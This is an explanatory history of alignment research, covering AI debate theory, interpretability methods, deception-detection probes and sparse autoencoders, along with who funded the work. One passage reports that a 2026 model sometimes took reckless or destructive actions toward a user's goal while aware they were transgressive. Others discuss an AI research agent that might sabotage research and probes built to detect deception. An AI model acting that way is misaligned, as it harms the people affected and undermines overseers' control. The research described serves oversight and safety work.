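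No single institution led the move to language models. The New York researchers thank the National Science Foundation, Open Philanthropy, and Eric and Wendy Schmidt, and OpenAI gave them access to GPT-4. Khan and colleagues came from University College London, the speech-technology company Speechmatics, the research training programme MATS, Anthropic, and two safety non-profits, Redwood Research and FAR AI. Everyone on Kenton's team worked at Google DeepMind. Anthropic also had its own debate project, which *Anthropic Fall 2023 Debate Progress Update* traces to the 2018 proposal. Samuel Bowman, the senior author of the New York study, worked at both New York University and Anthropic.

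The closest thing to large-scale use of debate that Li and colleagues mention is a 2025 mathematics model from DeepSeek. During its training, one model criticized a proof and another criticized that criticism.

### Repairing the theory

While these tests went on, three theorists then at Google DeepMind, Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, tried to remove the assumption of unlimited computing power. *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (2023) describes their design for debates that an honest side can win with a feasible amount of computing, even against a liar that uses exponentially more. One debater, Alice, shows each step of a long computation. The other, Bob, can stop it at any step he believes is wrong, and the judge then checks only that step.

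Their method also handles chance, which the 2018 paper had left as an open problem. If a computation involves random events, a dishonest Alice could choose a series of outcomes that are each plausible but together very unlikely. In the new version, Alice states the probability of each outcome, and each side supplies a random number between 0 and 1. They add the two numbers and drop any whole part, and the result, which neither side can control alone, decides the outcome.

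The proofs don't translate directly into practice. *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* (Holland, Zhu and Xue, 2026) reproduces the protocol with its constants. If the disputed step is a human judgement, those constants require about 20 million samples of that judgement, even when the result is only mildly sensitive to errors. The method also works for a narrower range of problems than originally promised, because Alice must be able to lay out the whole computation step by step.

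*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (2025), by Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, describes a form of debate designed to handle obfuscated arguments. Alice breaks the problem into parts, and Bob estimates the probability that each part is right instead of having to find the flaw. Alice then has to pick a part where Bob's estimate is wrong, and the debate moves on to that part.

In the argument with one false step in 100, Bob can give every step a probability of 99%. If the steps are treated as independent, the chance that all of them are right is only 37%, so the argument no longer supports its conclusion. To defend it, Alice would have to show that a particular step should have a different probability, and she doesn't know where the flaw is either.

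But Bob could do the same to a correct argument, and Alice would then have to prove that a step was certain rather than 99% likely. The guarantee therefore covers only questions with a stable argument, one whose conclusion doesn't change when the estimates are slightly wrong. It also holds only on average over many questions, and Bob's best strategy depends on how Alice plays.

Li and colleagues removed the last two limits in October 2026. Suppose Alice claims that most of 99 published papers support a statistical assumption, and lists 66 that she says do. If her claim is false, at most 49 papers support it, so at least 17 of her 66 entries are false. Bob doesn't know which ones, but if he picks an entry at random, he has about a one-in-four chance of hitting a false one. Ten such picks would catch Alice about 95% of the time.

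If Alice says that only 50 of the 99 papers support the assumption, a single false entry would overturn the majority, and Bob would have to check all 50. The new rules let Bob object that the argument is too sensitive, and Alice then loses. Li and colleagues consider this reasonable, since people should distrust a conclusion that depends on every one of many fuzzy judgements. But Alice also loses when the true answer is 50 out of 99. A long mathematical proof is an extreme case because one bad step can ruin it, although computers can now check many proofs directly.

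They also proved that no method can do substantially better on the same problems while treating human judgement as a black box. Further progress will need either a different assumption about the judge or problems with more structure.

Even a perfect theorem would not show that a particular company's system is safe. *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (2025), by researchers at the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced AI, describes what else a developer would have to show. A safety case is a structured argument that a system is safe enough for a given use. This one concerns an AI agent that does research inside an AI company and might sabotage that research. The developer would have to show that the agent has become good at debate, that this skill makes it mostly honest, that it stays honest once in use, and that the company can tolerate its occasional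 errors. The experiments mainly address the second claim, and their results are mixed. The researchers presented the case as a sketch because much of the supporting research did not exist.

### From OpenAI to a government institute

Work on the theory of debate moved with Irving from one employer to the next, and the debate papers came out of OpenAI in 2018, Google DeepMind in 2023 and the UK AI Security Institute in 2025. *Geoffrey Irving*, a short biography from the non-profit AI safety organization LawZero, records that he worked on automated theorem proving at Google Brain, led the Reflection team at OpenAI and then the Scalable Alignment team at DeepMind, and later became the institute's Chief Scientist.

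The money came first from OpenAI's backers, then from Google and then from British taxpayers, but the research question stayed much the same. The work also continued at the places Irving left. Jonah Brown-Cohen stayed at Google DeepMind and co-wrote the October 2026 paper with researchers in Texas and Berkeley.

That paper acknowledges support for one lead author from a Coefficient Giving grant to the complexity theorist Scott Aaronson, and for the other from a machine-learning institute funded by the National Science Foundation. Holland and colleagues work at CSIRO, Australia's national science agency, so a second government is now paying for research on debate. Irving has also remained active, co-writing *Debate is efficient with your time* (2026), which belongs to a line of research on judges who inspect only a small part of a much larger computation.

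Governments may have taken an interest in debate partly because companies have no urgent need for it. If debate adds little to the accuracy of today's judges, it won't immediately improve a product, and its supporters mainly expect it to matter once AI systems are far more capable than the people checking them.

Irving did not stay long at the British institute's alignment team, which also ran a grant programme called the Alignment Project. In June 2026, *Import AI 461* reported that researchers from the team had joined others from Timaeus, an alignment theory start-up, to found a non-profit called Sequent (Clark, 2026). Sequent has since changed its name to Resolution, and the careers organization 80,000 Hours describes Irving as its cofounder and chief scientist. Resolution plans to pursue several lines of research that its founders think are under-resourced.

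## Interpretability tools: probes, attribution maps and causal interventions

Preference learning and debate both rely on what a system says or does. Interpretability researchers look inside the network instead, which could help if a system behaves well only when someone is judging it. Anyone with a copy of a model can read every number it computes, but there are billions of these numbers and they are unlabeled.

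An attribution map shows which parts of a neural network's input affected its output. A linear probe tests what information a layer's activity contains. In activation patching, researchers copy activity from one run of a network into another to find out what causes an output. Universities did most of the early work on all three, usually for reasons unrelated to alignment.

### Attribution maps

Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013), in *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*, wanted to know which pixels led an image network to its answer. Their method, developed at the University of Oxford, uses the gradient, which measures how much the network's score for a category changes when a pixel changes slightly:

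M = |∂S / ∂x|

Here S is the score for the category, such as "bird", x is the brightness of a pixel, and M is that pixel's importance on the map. Suppose brightening a pixel on the beak by 0.01 raises the bird score by 0.03, while the same change to a pixel of sky raises it by 0.001. The gradients are 3 and 0.1, so the beak pixel is 30 times as bright on the map. One backward pass, the method already used to calculate gradients in training, gives the values for every pixel.

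The Oxford group tested the maps in a 2013 competition to draw boxes around objects in photographs. Their network had learned only from labels such as "dog", without boxes showing where the dog was. All five of its guesses missed in 46.4% of images. The winning entry, which had learned from boxes, missed in 29.9%. But the group's entry from the year before had also learned from boxes and missed in 50.0%, so the maps did contain information about where objects were.

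Simonyan and colleagues credit David Baehrens and others with using a similar gradient in 2010 to explain simpler classifiers. A month before the Oxford paper, *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks* (2013) described a more direct approach, in which researchers cover part of an image and check whether the model's classification changes.

Gradients describe only small changes. If a network's score for "bird" is already near its maximum, changing any one pixel may hardly affect it, even though removing the whole beak would lower it. Researchers soon proposed variants to deal with this and to produce cleaner pictures. One of them, integrated gradients, adds up the gradients as the image fades in from black and multiplies the result by the image itself.

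### The scrambled-weights test

By 2018 there were many of these methods, and people often chose between them by eye. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) proposed two tests of whether a map depends on the network at all. In one, they replaced a trained network's weights with random numbers, one block of layers at a time, starting nearest the output. In the other, they trained a network on shuffled labels until it had memorized more than 95% of them. Such a network does no better than chance on new images. A map that explains what a network has learned should change a great deal in both tests.

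Plain gradient maps, the kind Simonyan and colleagues used, passed, as did Grad-CAM, which works from the network's last image-processing layer. Guided backpropagation and guided Grad-CAM, two popular methods that produce sharper pictures, failed. Their maps of a junco, a small bird, looked the same after the team randomized all 17 blocks of the network. The maps also resembled the output of an edge detector, a standard image-processing tool that uses no trained network. Someone checking a medical system with such a map might see a convincing outline of a tumour that revealed nothing about how the system made its diagnosis.

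Integrated gradients gave a mixed result. The bird's outline remained visible after most of the network had been randomized, because the method multiplies by the input image. But the pattern of positive and negative values changed almost at once, so a numerical comparison that kept the signs detected the difference. *Is Task-Agnostic Explainable AI a Myth?* (2023) notes that only two of the tested methods fully passed, and that the numerical and visual results disagreed for some of the others.

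*Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) replied that some of the failures might come from the choice of tasks. The original results give this some support, since Adebayo and colleagues found that the image showed through most strongly with handwritten digits on an empty background, where a map has little else to highlight. They also accepted that a map unaffected by training might still reveal something about the network's architecture. These points weaken the case against particular methods, but a map that looks the same for a trained network and a random one remains hard to defend.

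Passing the test proves less than failing it, because a map can respond to the weights and still mislead. *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023), a textbook, describes passing as a necessary condition that even the simplest method should meet. Researchers still use the test, and *Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025) applied it to maps from a newer type of image network.

### Linear probes

Attribution maps show which parts of an input influenced a network's answer, but not what information its intermediate layers contain. Alain and Bengio (2016), at the University of Montreal, proposed a way to measure this in *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes*. They recorded one layer's activity on many images and, without changing the network, trained a simple linear classifier, or probe, to predict each image's category from that activity alone. They compared the probes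 to thermometers placed at different points in the network.

For a yes-or-no question, a probe computes

p = 1 / (1 + exp(−(w·h + b)))

where h is the list of numbers that make up the layer's activity, w is a list of learned weights, and b is a learned constant. The expression w·h means multiplying each number by its weight and adding the results. Suppose a layer has only two numbers and the probe has learned weights of 2 and −1 and a constant of −1. Activity of (2, 1) gives a total of 2 and a probability of 88%. Activity of (0.5, 1) gives −1 and 27%.

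In ResNet-50, an image network that sorts photographs into 1,000 categories, a probe on the raw pixels was wrong 99% of the time. The error fell to 94% after the first block of layers and to 31% after the last. Later layers can't add information about the photograph, but each layer puts the information into a form that is easier to use. Alain and Bengio illustrated this with a picture of a lion and the computer file behind it. Both hold the same information, but nobody could read the file fast enough to run away.

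Their results also showed that a successful probe doesn't prove the network has learned anything about the property being probed. On handwritten digits, a probe on the pixels had an error of about 8%, and passing the images through a network with random weights cut this to about 2%. The information may already have been in the input, and the probe may have learned most of the task itself.

In August 2020, a LessWrong post by a writer using the name nostalgebraist described the logit lens, a way to read a language model's layers without training a probe. A language model normally turns the activity of its last layer into a prediction of the next word. The logit lens applies the same final step to earlier layers. For a sentence such as "The Eiffel Tower is in", the top prediction might be "France" in the middle layers and "Paris" only in the later ones. Nostalgebraist worked on it as a hobby,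 using OpenAI's openly released GPT-2. The textbook *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) teaches the logit lens alongside probes.

### Changing the activity inside a network

Probes and the logit lens show what information is present in a network's activity, but the network may not be using it. To find out whether it is, researchers have to change the activity and see whether the output changes. The theory for doing this came from medical statistics.

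Judea Pearl, a computer scientist at the University of California, Los Angeles, worked out a general account in *Direct and Indirect Effects* (2001). In one of his examples, a drug gives patients headaches, and the aspirin they take for the headaches also affects the disease. The drug's total effect is therefore partly direct and partly due to the aspirin. To isolate the aspirin's part, one would like to know how patients would do without the drug but with the aspirin they would have taken with it. *Causal Etiology of the Research of James M. Robins* (2015) points out that Pearl's definition of the direct effect came from a 1992 paper by the epidemiologists James Robins and Sander Greenland, who used a different name for it. By the standard used for earlier cases, Robins and Greenland deserve some of the credit for the core idea.

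Vig, Gehrmann and colleagues (2020), in *Causal Mediation Analysis for Interpreting Neural NLP*, treated parts of a language model as mediators, the intermediate steps through which a cause produces its effect. They gave GPT-2 the words "The nurse said that" and found a 22.4% probability that the next word was "she" and a 3.1% probability that it was "he", a ratio of "he" to "she" of 0.14. Changing "nurse" to "man" raised the ratio to 13.1. They then kept "nurse" but set one component of the model to the value it had taken for "man". If the ratio moved towards 13.1, that component was passing on information about gender.

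A network is a much better subject for causal experiments than a patient, because a researcher can run the same sentence through the same network as often as necessary, whereas nobody can observe the same person both with and without a drug. Vig and colleagues found that a small part of the model accounted for most of the bias. In two sets of test sentences, changing between 4% and 8% of the attention heads, which move information between words, had the same effect as changing all of them. Larger models were generally more biased.

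A Stanford group published much the same operation in *Neural Natural Language Inference Models Partially Embed Theories of Lexical Entailment* (Geiger, Richardson and Potts, 2020), calling it an interchange intervention. The two papers appeared within days of each other in April 2020, so the groups almost certainly developed it independently.

Geiger, Lu and colleagues at Stanford wanted to test whether a network follows a particular algorithm. *Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks* (2021) gives the example of a network that adds three numbers. Suppose a researcher thinks the network adds the first two numbers and then the third, and that a certain group of neurons holds the first sum. Given 1, 2 and 3, the network answers 6. The researcher then runs it on 4, 5 and 6, copies the activity of those neurons, and pastes it into the first run. If the guess is right, the neurons now hold 9 instead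 of 3, and the network should answer 12. If this works for every pair of inputs, Geiger, Lu and colleagues call the algorithm a causal abstraction of the network.

They tried this on models that judge whether one sentence follows from another. A model built on Google's BERT got 88% right, and an older type of network got 46%. The BERT model's internal steps matched a logical procedure the researchers had written down on a sizeable share of the examples, and the older network's steps matched it on far fewer. They also compared the method with probes, which found the relation between two phrases at nearly every location tested. Swaps showed that the model used it at only a few of them. *Causal Abstraction* (2023) later turned the approach into a general theory, and *Interpretability at Scale* (2023) applied it to the chatbot model Alpaca.

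### Finding a fact

Activation patching is now the usual name for this operation. *PatchLens* (2026), which adapts it for people without technical training, explains it with two example sentences. A model completes "The Eiffel Tower is in" with "Paris" and "The Colosseum is in" with "Rome". Researchers copy the model's activity at one layer and one word from the first run into the second. If the model then completes the second sentence with "Paris", the copied activity was enough to change the answer.

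The work that did most to bring this method to larger language models was a search for where they store facts. Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022), in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, ran GPT-2 XL, with 1.5 billion parameters, three times on sentences such as "The Space Needle is in downtown". The first run was normal and gave "Seattle". In the second, they added random noise to the words "Space Needle", which usually spoiled the answer. In the third, they kept the noise but restored the activity at one layer and one word. The indirect effect of that activity is

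IE = P(restored) − P(noisy)

where each P is the probability of the correct answer. If noise cuts the probability of "Seattle" to 5% and restoring one piece of activity raises it to 40%, the indirect effect is 35 percentage points.

Across 1,000 facts, the noise lowered the probability of the right answer by an average of 18.6 points. Restoring the activity at layer 15 of 48, on the last word of the subject, recovered 8.7 of those points. Most of this recovery came from the parts of the layer that process each word separately, so the team concluded that these parts store facts. They then changed the weights of one such part so that the model would place the Space Needle in Paris. In a test with 7,500 false facts, the edited models almost always favoured the new answer, and they still did so for 96.4% of rephrased prompts. The edits left facts about similar subjects mostly unchanged.

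Meng and colleagues took the success of these edits as confirmation of where facts are stored. In 2023 Peter Hase and others found that tracing was a poor guide to which layer is best to edit, so a successful edit is weaker evidence of where a fact is stored than it seems. *A Mechanistic Lens on Semantic Conflicts* (2026) describes how patching results in general can depend heavily on which prompts are used and what is measured. A network may also have several routes to the same answer, so removing one may change nothing. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) therefore recommends combining several kinds of evidence. Restoring the activity should bring the behaviour back, removing it should destroy the behaviour, and both effects should hold on new examples.

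### Circuits at OpenAI

While the university groups were developing these experiments, a team at OpenAI was trying to work out what individual neurons do and how they connect. Chris Olah and colleagues described the programme in "Zoom In" in March 2020, with examples from an image network. They used the term "circuit" for a group of connected neurons that does a recognizable job. In one circuit, neurons that respond to car windows, bodies and wheels connect to a neuron that responds to cars. The connections make this neuron respond most strongly when the windows are at the top and the wheels at the bottom.

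The team generated images that made a neuron as active as possible, to see what it responded to. This technique also came from universities: Dumitru Erhan and others in Montreal described it in 2009, and Simonyan and colleagues used it in 2013 to show what a network had learned to classify as a goose or an ostrich. The company's contribution was to follow the connections neuron by neuron, which takes a lot of staff time and doesn't fit easily into a three-year doctoral grant. Olah had worked on similar questions at Google and later helped to found Anthropic, where the work on circuits moved to language models.

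The circuits team relied heavily on inspection, while later researchers used patching as a more rigorous test. In 2022 a group at Redwood Research used patching to find a circuit in the smallest GPT-2 model. The circuit completes sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the shop, John gave a drink to" with the right name, in this case "Mary".

### DARPA's Explainable AI programme

The largest government effort of the period, DARPA's Explainable AI (XAI) programme, aimed instead to help ordinary users understand AI systems and trust them no more than they deserved. DARPA planned the programme in 2015, started it in 2017 and ended it in 2021, according to *DARPA's Explainable AI (XAI) program* by Gunning, Vorm and colleagues. A 2017 programme update by David Gunning lists questions that users should be able to answer, such as when a system will fail and how to correct its errors.

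Eleven teams from universities, companies and research institutes built systems that could explain their decisions. A twelfth studied the psychology of explanation, and the Naval Research Laboratory helped run the evaluation. Under the call for proposals, quoted in *DARPA accepting proposals for explainable AI*, some teams had to pick out events of interest in collections of different media, and others had to explain the choices of an autonomous system on simulated missions. DARPA also asked for a library of software that defence agencies and companies could use afterwards.

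The teams tested their explanations on people, measuring whether users understood the system better, trusted it appropriately and did better at the task. In their retrospective, Gunning and colleagues reported that users preferred systems that gave explanations, but that the explanations improved performance only when the task was hard enough for the user to need them. They also found that explanations were most useful when the AI was wrong, and that complicated ones could make performance worse by giving the user more to think about.

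These user studies test whether people can use an explanation. The scrambled-weights test doesn't measure this, and an accurate explanation is no help if nobody can use it. But people may well like an explanation that has little to do with the system's reasoning, since the attribution maps that failed the 2018 test were among the clearest to look at.

XAI also funded some work meant for researchers rather than ordinary users, including the method of Meng and colleagues, who acknowledge an XAI contract. DARPA deserves more credit for this work than for the robot-control algorithms it supported at Berkeley, because it had set out to fund better explanations of AI systems.

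### Who paid

| Work | Institution | Funding named by the authors |
|---|---|---|
| Simonyan and colleagues, 2013 | Oxford | European Research Council; a graphics processor donated by NVIDIA |
| Alain and Bengio, 2016 | Montreal | Canadian and Quebec science agencies; Canada Research Chairs; CIFAR; public computing centres |
| Adebayo and colleagues, 2018 | Google Brain and Berkeley | No grant |
| Vig and colleagues, 2020 | Palo Alto Research Center, Harvard, the Technion and Tel Aviv | Siebel Fellowship; a Harvard research initiative |
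| Geiger and colleagues, 2021 | Stanford | Faculty grants from Facebook and Google |
| Meng and colleagues, 2022 | MIT, Northeastern and the Technion | Open Philanthropy; two DARPA programmes; Israel Science Foundation; Azrieli Foundation |

Science agencies played a larger part here than in preference learning, where most of the early university papers had defence money. The Open Philanthropy award to Meng and colleagues is the only grant in the table with "alignment" in its name, and it came after others had developed the basic method. Yonatan Belinkov of the Technion worked on both the 2020 study of gender bias and the 2022 study of facts, so the method probably spread through him as well as through citations.

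The university work also depended on company spending that the acknowledgements don't show. Vig, Meng and their colleagues all studied versions of GPT-2, which OpenAI had paid to train and then released. They needed an open-weight model because they could not have changed a model's internal activity by asking a chatbot questions.

### Who uses the tools now

Of these tools, linear probes have gone furthest toward practical use. Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) report in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* that Google uses them in Gemini to detect people seeking help with cyberattacks. They credit Alain and Bengio with introducing the linear probe. Probes are attractive mainly for their low cost, because they reuse activity that the model has already computed, whereas having a second language model read every request can double the expense. The team's best probes were about as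 accurate as a Gemini model asked to do the same job, at less than a ten-thousandth of the cost. Accuracy improved further when a language model judged the 8% of cases in which the probe was least certain, although the margin of error was wide.

Long prompts caused trouble because a probe that averages over the whole text may miss ten harmful words in a prompt of 10,000. One of the team's new designs picks out the highest-scoring words instead. None of the improvements helped much against attackers who kept changing their approach until something worked.

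Other companies report similar results. Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026) combined a linear probe on Claude Sonnet 4 with separate language models that screen conversations. The combination worked well because the probe and the models tended to make different mistakes.

Alfano, Stein and colleagues (2026), in *Monitoring Activations for Real-Time Detection of Cyber Misuse*, built a probe for a model made by their employer, Reflection AI. Unlike a linear probe, it keeps a running memory of the conversation. It caught 93.1% of harmful passages, compared with 72.7% for a language model reading the text, but it had the advantage of training on more than a million passages labelled under the company's own policy. With one extra graphics processor, the probe slowed the system's output by only 0.6%. When the researchers replayed recorded attacks, the estimated success rate fell from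 8.27% to 0.56%, but those attackers had no chance to adapt to the probe.

Detecting deception is harder than detecting requests for malware. *One Probe Won't Catch Them All* (2026) compared 2,000 probes and found that choosing the best single one improved detection only modestly. Probes matched to particular kinds of deception could do much better, but developers would need to know which kind to expect.

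Activation patching remains mainly a research tool. In 2026, *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Understand Instructions?* used it to study whether robot-control models understand instructions, and *A Unifying Perspective on Language Model Representations* used it to study how the open-weight model OLMo-2 represents sentence structure. A full search takes a lot of compute because each location needs its own run. A ten-word prompt in a model with 48 layers needs 480 runs, and testing the separate parts of each layer needs more. Attribution patching, a variant that takes less compute, uses gradients to estimate all the effects at once. Researchers then check the most promising locations with exact patching.

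Safety assessments also use gradients, now to identify parts of the network instead of pixels. Anthropic used them on Claude Mythos Preview to find which sparse autoencoder features affected an output, according to *White-Box Interpretability*, a summary of the company's methods. For Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic also tried attribution graphs, which trace how such features influence one another and extend the earlier work on circuits.

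In its 2026 safety report on Claude Mythos 5, Anthropic said the model sometimes took reckless or destructive actions to achieve a user's goal. The company's analysis of the model's internal activity indicated that the model was aware these actions were transgressive as it took them. Transcripts alone might not have shown this. But like a probe, such an analysis can't show that the activity causes the behaviour unless someone also changes the activity and checks whether the behaviour changes.

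## Interpretability tools: sparse autoencoders

Sparse autoencoders break a network's activity into thousands or millions of simpler patterns, called features, and researchers then try to work out what each feature means. Unlike linear probes, which find only what researchers already know to look for because somebody has to label their training examples, sparse autoencoders need no labels. The mathematics comes from research on vision in the brain. Much of the interpretability field took up the method between 2022 and 2024, but in 2025 one of the groups that had invested most in it decided to cut back.

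### More concepts than neurons

The simplest way to read a network, one neuron at a time, works poorly because many neurons respond to things that seem to have nothing in common. A famous neuron in an image network responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars.

The leading explanation has been superposition. On this view, a network has more concepts to store than it has neurons, so it represents each concept by a combination of neurons, and each neuron takes part in many concepts. Each combination is a direction in the space of possible activity. A layer of two neurons has room for only two directions at right angles, so a third concept has to overlap with the others. The overlap does little harm if the concepts rarely occur together. The blog post *God Help Us, Let's Try To Understand AI Monosemanticity* describes this as every AI having a bigger AI inside it.

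In September 2022, Nelson Elhage and others at Anthropic showed in *Toy Models of Superposition* that superposition can happen. They trained tiny networks to compress five features into two numbers and then recover them. When every feature was active all the time, the network kept the two most important and dropped the rest. When each feature was rarely active, it kept all five and spread their directions out like the points of a pentagon. The experiment did not show that superposition explains the confusing neurons in real models.

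### Paying for each feature

A sparse autoencoder is a second, much simpler network that learns to rewrite the first network's activity as a few active features out of a long list. In the version that Cunningham, Ewart and colleagues (2023), in *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models*, used, the strengths of the features are

c = ReLU(Mx + b)

where x is the recorded activity, each row of M is the direction of one feature, b is a list of learned constants, and ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. The autoencoder then multiplies each direction by its strength and adds up the results to get x̂, a reconstruction of the original activity. Training minimizes

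L = ‖x − x̂‖² + α‖c‖₁

The first term is the squared error of the reconstruction. The second is α times the sum of all the strengths, where α sets the size of the penalty for using features.

Suppose a layer has two neurons with activity (3, 4), and the autoencoder has three features with directions (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.6, 0.8). It can reconstruct the activity perfectly by using the first feature at strength 3 and the second at strength 4, or by using only the third at strength 5. With α at 0.1, the penalty is 0.7 for the first solution and 0.5 for the second, so training favours the single feature. If that feature is active only on legal text, researchers can name a pattern that neither neuron revealed alone.

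This penalty also rewards the autoencoder for understating how active a feature is. Lowering a feature's strength from 5 to 4.95 adds 0.0025 to the error but reduces the penalty by 0.005. Later designs avoid the problem by counting the active features instead of adding up their strengths.

Researchers hope that a description using few features will also be one people can understand. They have to check this separately, because nothing in the loss function refers to meaning.

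### From the visual cortex to the word "tie"

In *Emergence of simple-cell receptive field properties by learning a sparse code* (1996), Bruno Olshausen and David Field, then in Cornell University's psychology department, tried to explain why certain cells in the first area of the mammalian visual cortex respond to edges at a particular place, angle and scale. They wondered whether the cells do this because it is an efficient way to describe the natural world. They wrote a program that learned a set of small image elements from photographs of natural scenes. It had to rebuild each patch of a photograph by adding elements together, with a penalty for using many of them. The elements it learned looked much like the patterns that the cells respond to, although the program had not been given any information about edges.

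A companion paper by Olshausen and Field (1996) began as a talk at a workshop on information theory and the brain. The US National Institute of Mental Health supported both men, so a medical research budget partly paid for the core idea behind sparse autoencoders.

Engineers who work with sound and images call such a set of elements a dictionary. Most had used dictionaries fixed in advance, and learning one from the data was an improvement. By 2006, Michal Aharon, Michael Elad and Alfred Bruckstein at the Technion had published K-SVD, a widely used algorithm for learning dictionaries. That year a Stanford group that included Andrew Ng, who had earlier worked on inverse reinforcement learning, published faster algorithms for sparse coding. Cunningham and colleagues cite the Stanford paper and a 1997 paper by Olshausen and Field as the sources of their technique.

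The method reached language through word vectors, lists of numbers that represent words according to the company they keep. In 2015 Manaal Faruqui and others applied sparse coding to these vectors to get representations that were useful for many language tasks. That work helped to inspire a Princeton study of ambiguous words by Arora, Li and colleagues (2016), in *Linear Algebraic Structure of Word Senses, with Applications to Polysemy*. A word such as "tie" has one vector but several meanings, including a piece of clothing and a drawn match. The Princeton group argued that its vector is approximately a weighted sum:

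v(tie) ≈ α₁v(clothing) + α₂v(match) + …

In their theory, a word's vector is a weighted mixture of vectors for its meanings, and each weight is the share of the word's uses that have that meaning. To test this, they merged pairs of unrelated words into invented ones and compared the resulting vectors with the predicted mixtures. With 1,000 pairs, the average similarity was 0.91 on a scale where 1 means the same direction. With 30,000 pairs, it fell to 0.77. Sparse coding then recovered the meanings from about 2,000 elements shared across words. One element might stand for clothing in general, linking the necktie sense of "tie" to "shoe" and "jacket".

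*Transformer visualization via dictionary learning* (Yun, Chen and colleagues, 2021) applied the same mathematics to the layers of Google's language model BERT. One of the resulting features was active when "left" was a verb meaning "departed". In the fourth layer, the strength of this feature alone separated the verb from other uses of "left" about as well as a version of BERT trained for the task. Another feature responded to measurements with a conversion in brackets, such as "56 inches (140 cm)". Researchers would probably not have thought to look for this feature with a probe.

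Olshausen, by then at Berkeley, was one of the four authors, so a person who had helped invent the idea also helped apply it to language models. His co-authors included Yann LeCun of Facebook and New York University. The four presented the work as a way to visualize language models and did not connect it with safety.

Their method had to solve a small optimization problem for every word it analysed. A trained autoencoder does this in a single step, which matters when there are billions of words.

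### Near-simultaneous work, 2022 and 2023

Three months after Anthropic published its work on toy models, Lee Sharkey, Dan Braun and Beren Millidge of the London start-up Conjecture posted an interim report on the Alignment Forum. They generated artificial data from features they had chosen and showed that a sparse autoencoder could recover those features. Academic papers disagree on the report's date. Cunningham and colleagues date it to 2023, while *Improving Robustness In Sparse Autoencoders via Masked Regularization* (2026) dates it to 2022.

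Cunningham and colleagues say the report motivated their work, and Sharkey joined as a co-author. Two of the five authors were affiliated with both EleutherAI, a non-profit research group started by online volunteers, and either the MATS training programme or the Bristol AI Safety Centre. Sharkey had moved to Apollo Research, and Robert Huben listed no institution. They mainly studied the 70-million- and 410-million-parameter versions of Pythia, EleutherAI's family of open-weight language models. One training run took less than an hour on a single graphics processor.

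To check whether the features meant anything, the team showed GPT-4 passages in which a feature was active and asked for a description. GPT-3.5 then used the description to predict the feature's activity in other passages. A feature's score was the correlation between predicted and actual activity. Features scored much higher than neurons in the early layers, but the advantage shrank in later layers and almost vanished in the last.

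Individual scores varied widely. A feature for words beginning with "w" scored 0.55, while one described as "actions performed by a subject or object" scored −0.11, so its description was misleading. Changing the model's internal activity gave stronger evidence. Removing a feature for apostrophes mainly made the model less likely to write "s" after one.

The reconstruction also lost information. When the researchers replaced one layer's activity in the smaller model with the autoencoder's reconstruction of it, the model's perplexity rose from 25 to 40. Perplexity is roughly the number of equally likely words a model is choosing between, so the model had become worse at predicting text.

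On 4 October 2023, a few weeks after that paper, Anthropic (2023) published *Towards Monosemanticity*, by Trenton Bricken and others. They studied a much smaller model, with one layer and 512 neurons, but in far more depth. Their autoencoders trained on eight billion samples of activity, at least 160 times as many as Cunningham's group used, and their largest dictionary had more than 130,000 features. A human rater scored from 0 to 14 how well a single explanation fitted each neuron or feature. The median score was 0 for neurons and 12 for features. Anthropic's *Decomposing language models into understandable components* adds that artificially activating a feature changed the model's output in predictable ways, and that different models learned largely the same features.

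The outsiders had shown that the method worked on ordinary, if small, language models, and Anthropic had shown how readable the features could be with enough data and staff. Neither result depended on the other, although both drew on Anthropic's toy models. Anthropic's information sheet *Unlocking AI understanding* credits its team with pioneering the use of dictionary learning on AI models, which is too generous given the 2021 work on BERT and the London report.

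### Millions of features

Anthropic quickly applied the method to a commercial model, publishing dictionaries for Claude 3 Sonnet in May 2024. The largest had 34 million features. *I am the Golden Gate Bridge* reports that features responded to the same concept in different languages and in pictures, and that related features lay near each other. For example, the Golden Gate Bridge feature was close to others connected with San Francisco. When Anthropic turned that feature up, Claude mentioned the bridge in almost every conversation. OpenAI soon published a dictionary of 16 million features for GPT-4.

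Outsiders could not build on most of this work because the models were private. In response, Google DeepMind trained autoencoders for its open-weight Gemma 2 models and released them for free. *Gemma Scope* (Lieberum, Rajamanoharan and colleagues, 2024) describes more than 400 of them, with over 30 million features in total, covering every layer of the models with two and nine billion parameters and part of the model with 27 billion. Many of the features probably overlap.

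The project used more than 20% of the computing that had gone into training GPT-3. A single graphics processor of the kind Cunningham's group used would have needed more than ten years to do that much computing, even at its theoretical top speed. The team stored about 22 million gigabytes of recorded model activity because this was far cheaper than running the models again for every experiment. Few universities could have done the same, but once Google had paid for the work, anyone could study the results on modest equipment.

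| Work | Institution | What the researchers broke down | Funding |
|---|---|---|---|
| Olshausen and Field, 1996 | Cornell | Photographs of nature | National Institute of Mental Health |
| Arora and colleagues, 2016 | Princeton | Word vectors | National Science Foundation; Simons Foundation; Office of Naval Research; IBM fellowship |
| Yun and colleagues, 2021 | Facebook, Berkeley and New York University | BERT | No grant named |
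| Cunningham and colleagues, 2023 | EleutherAI, MATS, Bristol AI Safety Centre and Apollo Research | Pythia | Long Term Future Fund; Open Philanthropy; AI Safety Support; computing from CoreWeave; credits from OpenAI |
| Anthropic, 2023 | Anthropic | A one-layer language model | Employer |
| Lieberum and colleagues, 2024 | Google DeepMind | Gemma 2 | Employer |

Philanthropic money came late and in small amounts. The Long Term Future Fund supported one author of the 2023 paper, Open Philanthropy supported another, and AI Safety Support funded the MATS programme that trained a third author. These funders had not paid for the core idea, but they paid people to turn it into a safety tool, a use the earlier sponsors had not intended.

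### Google DeepMind cuts back

In April 2024, the interpretability team at Google DeepMind said its two main goals were to scale sparse autoencoders to larger models and to do basic research on them. Eleven months later, it announced that it was making this research a lower priority.

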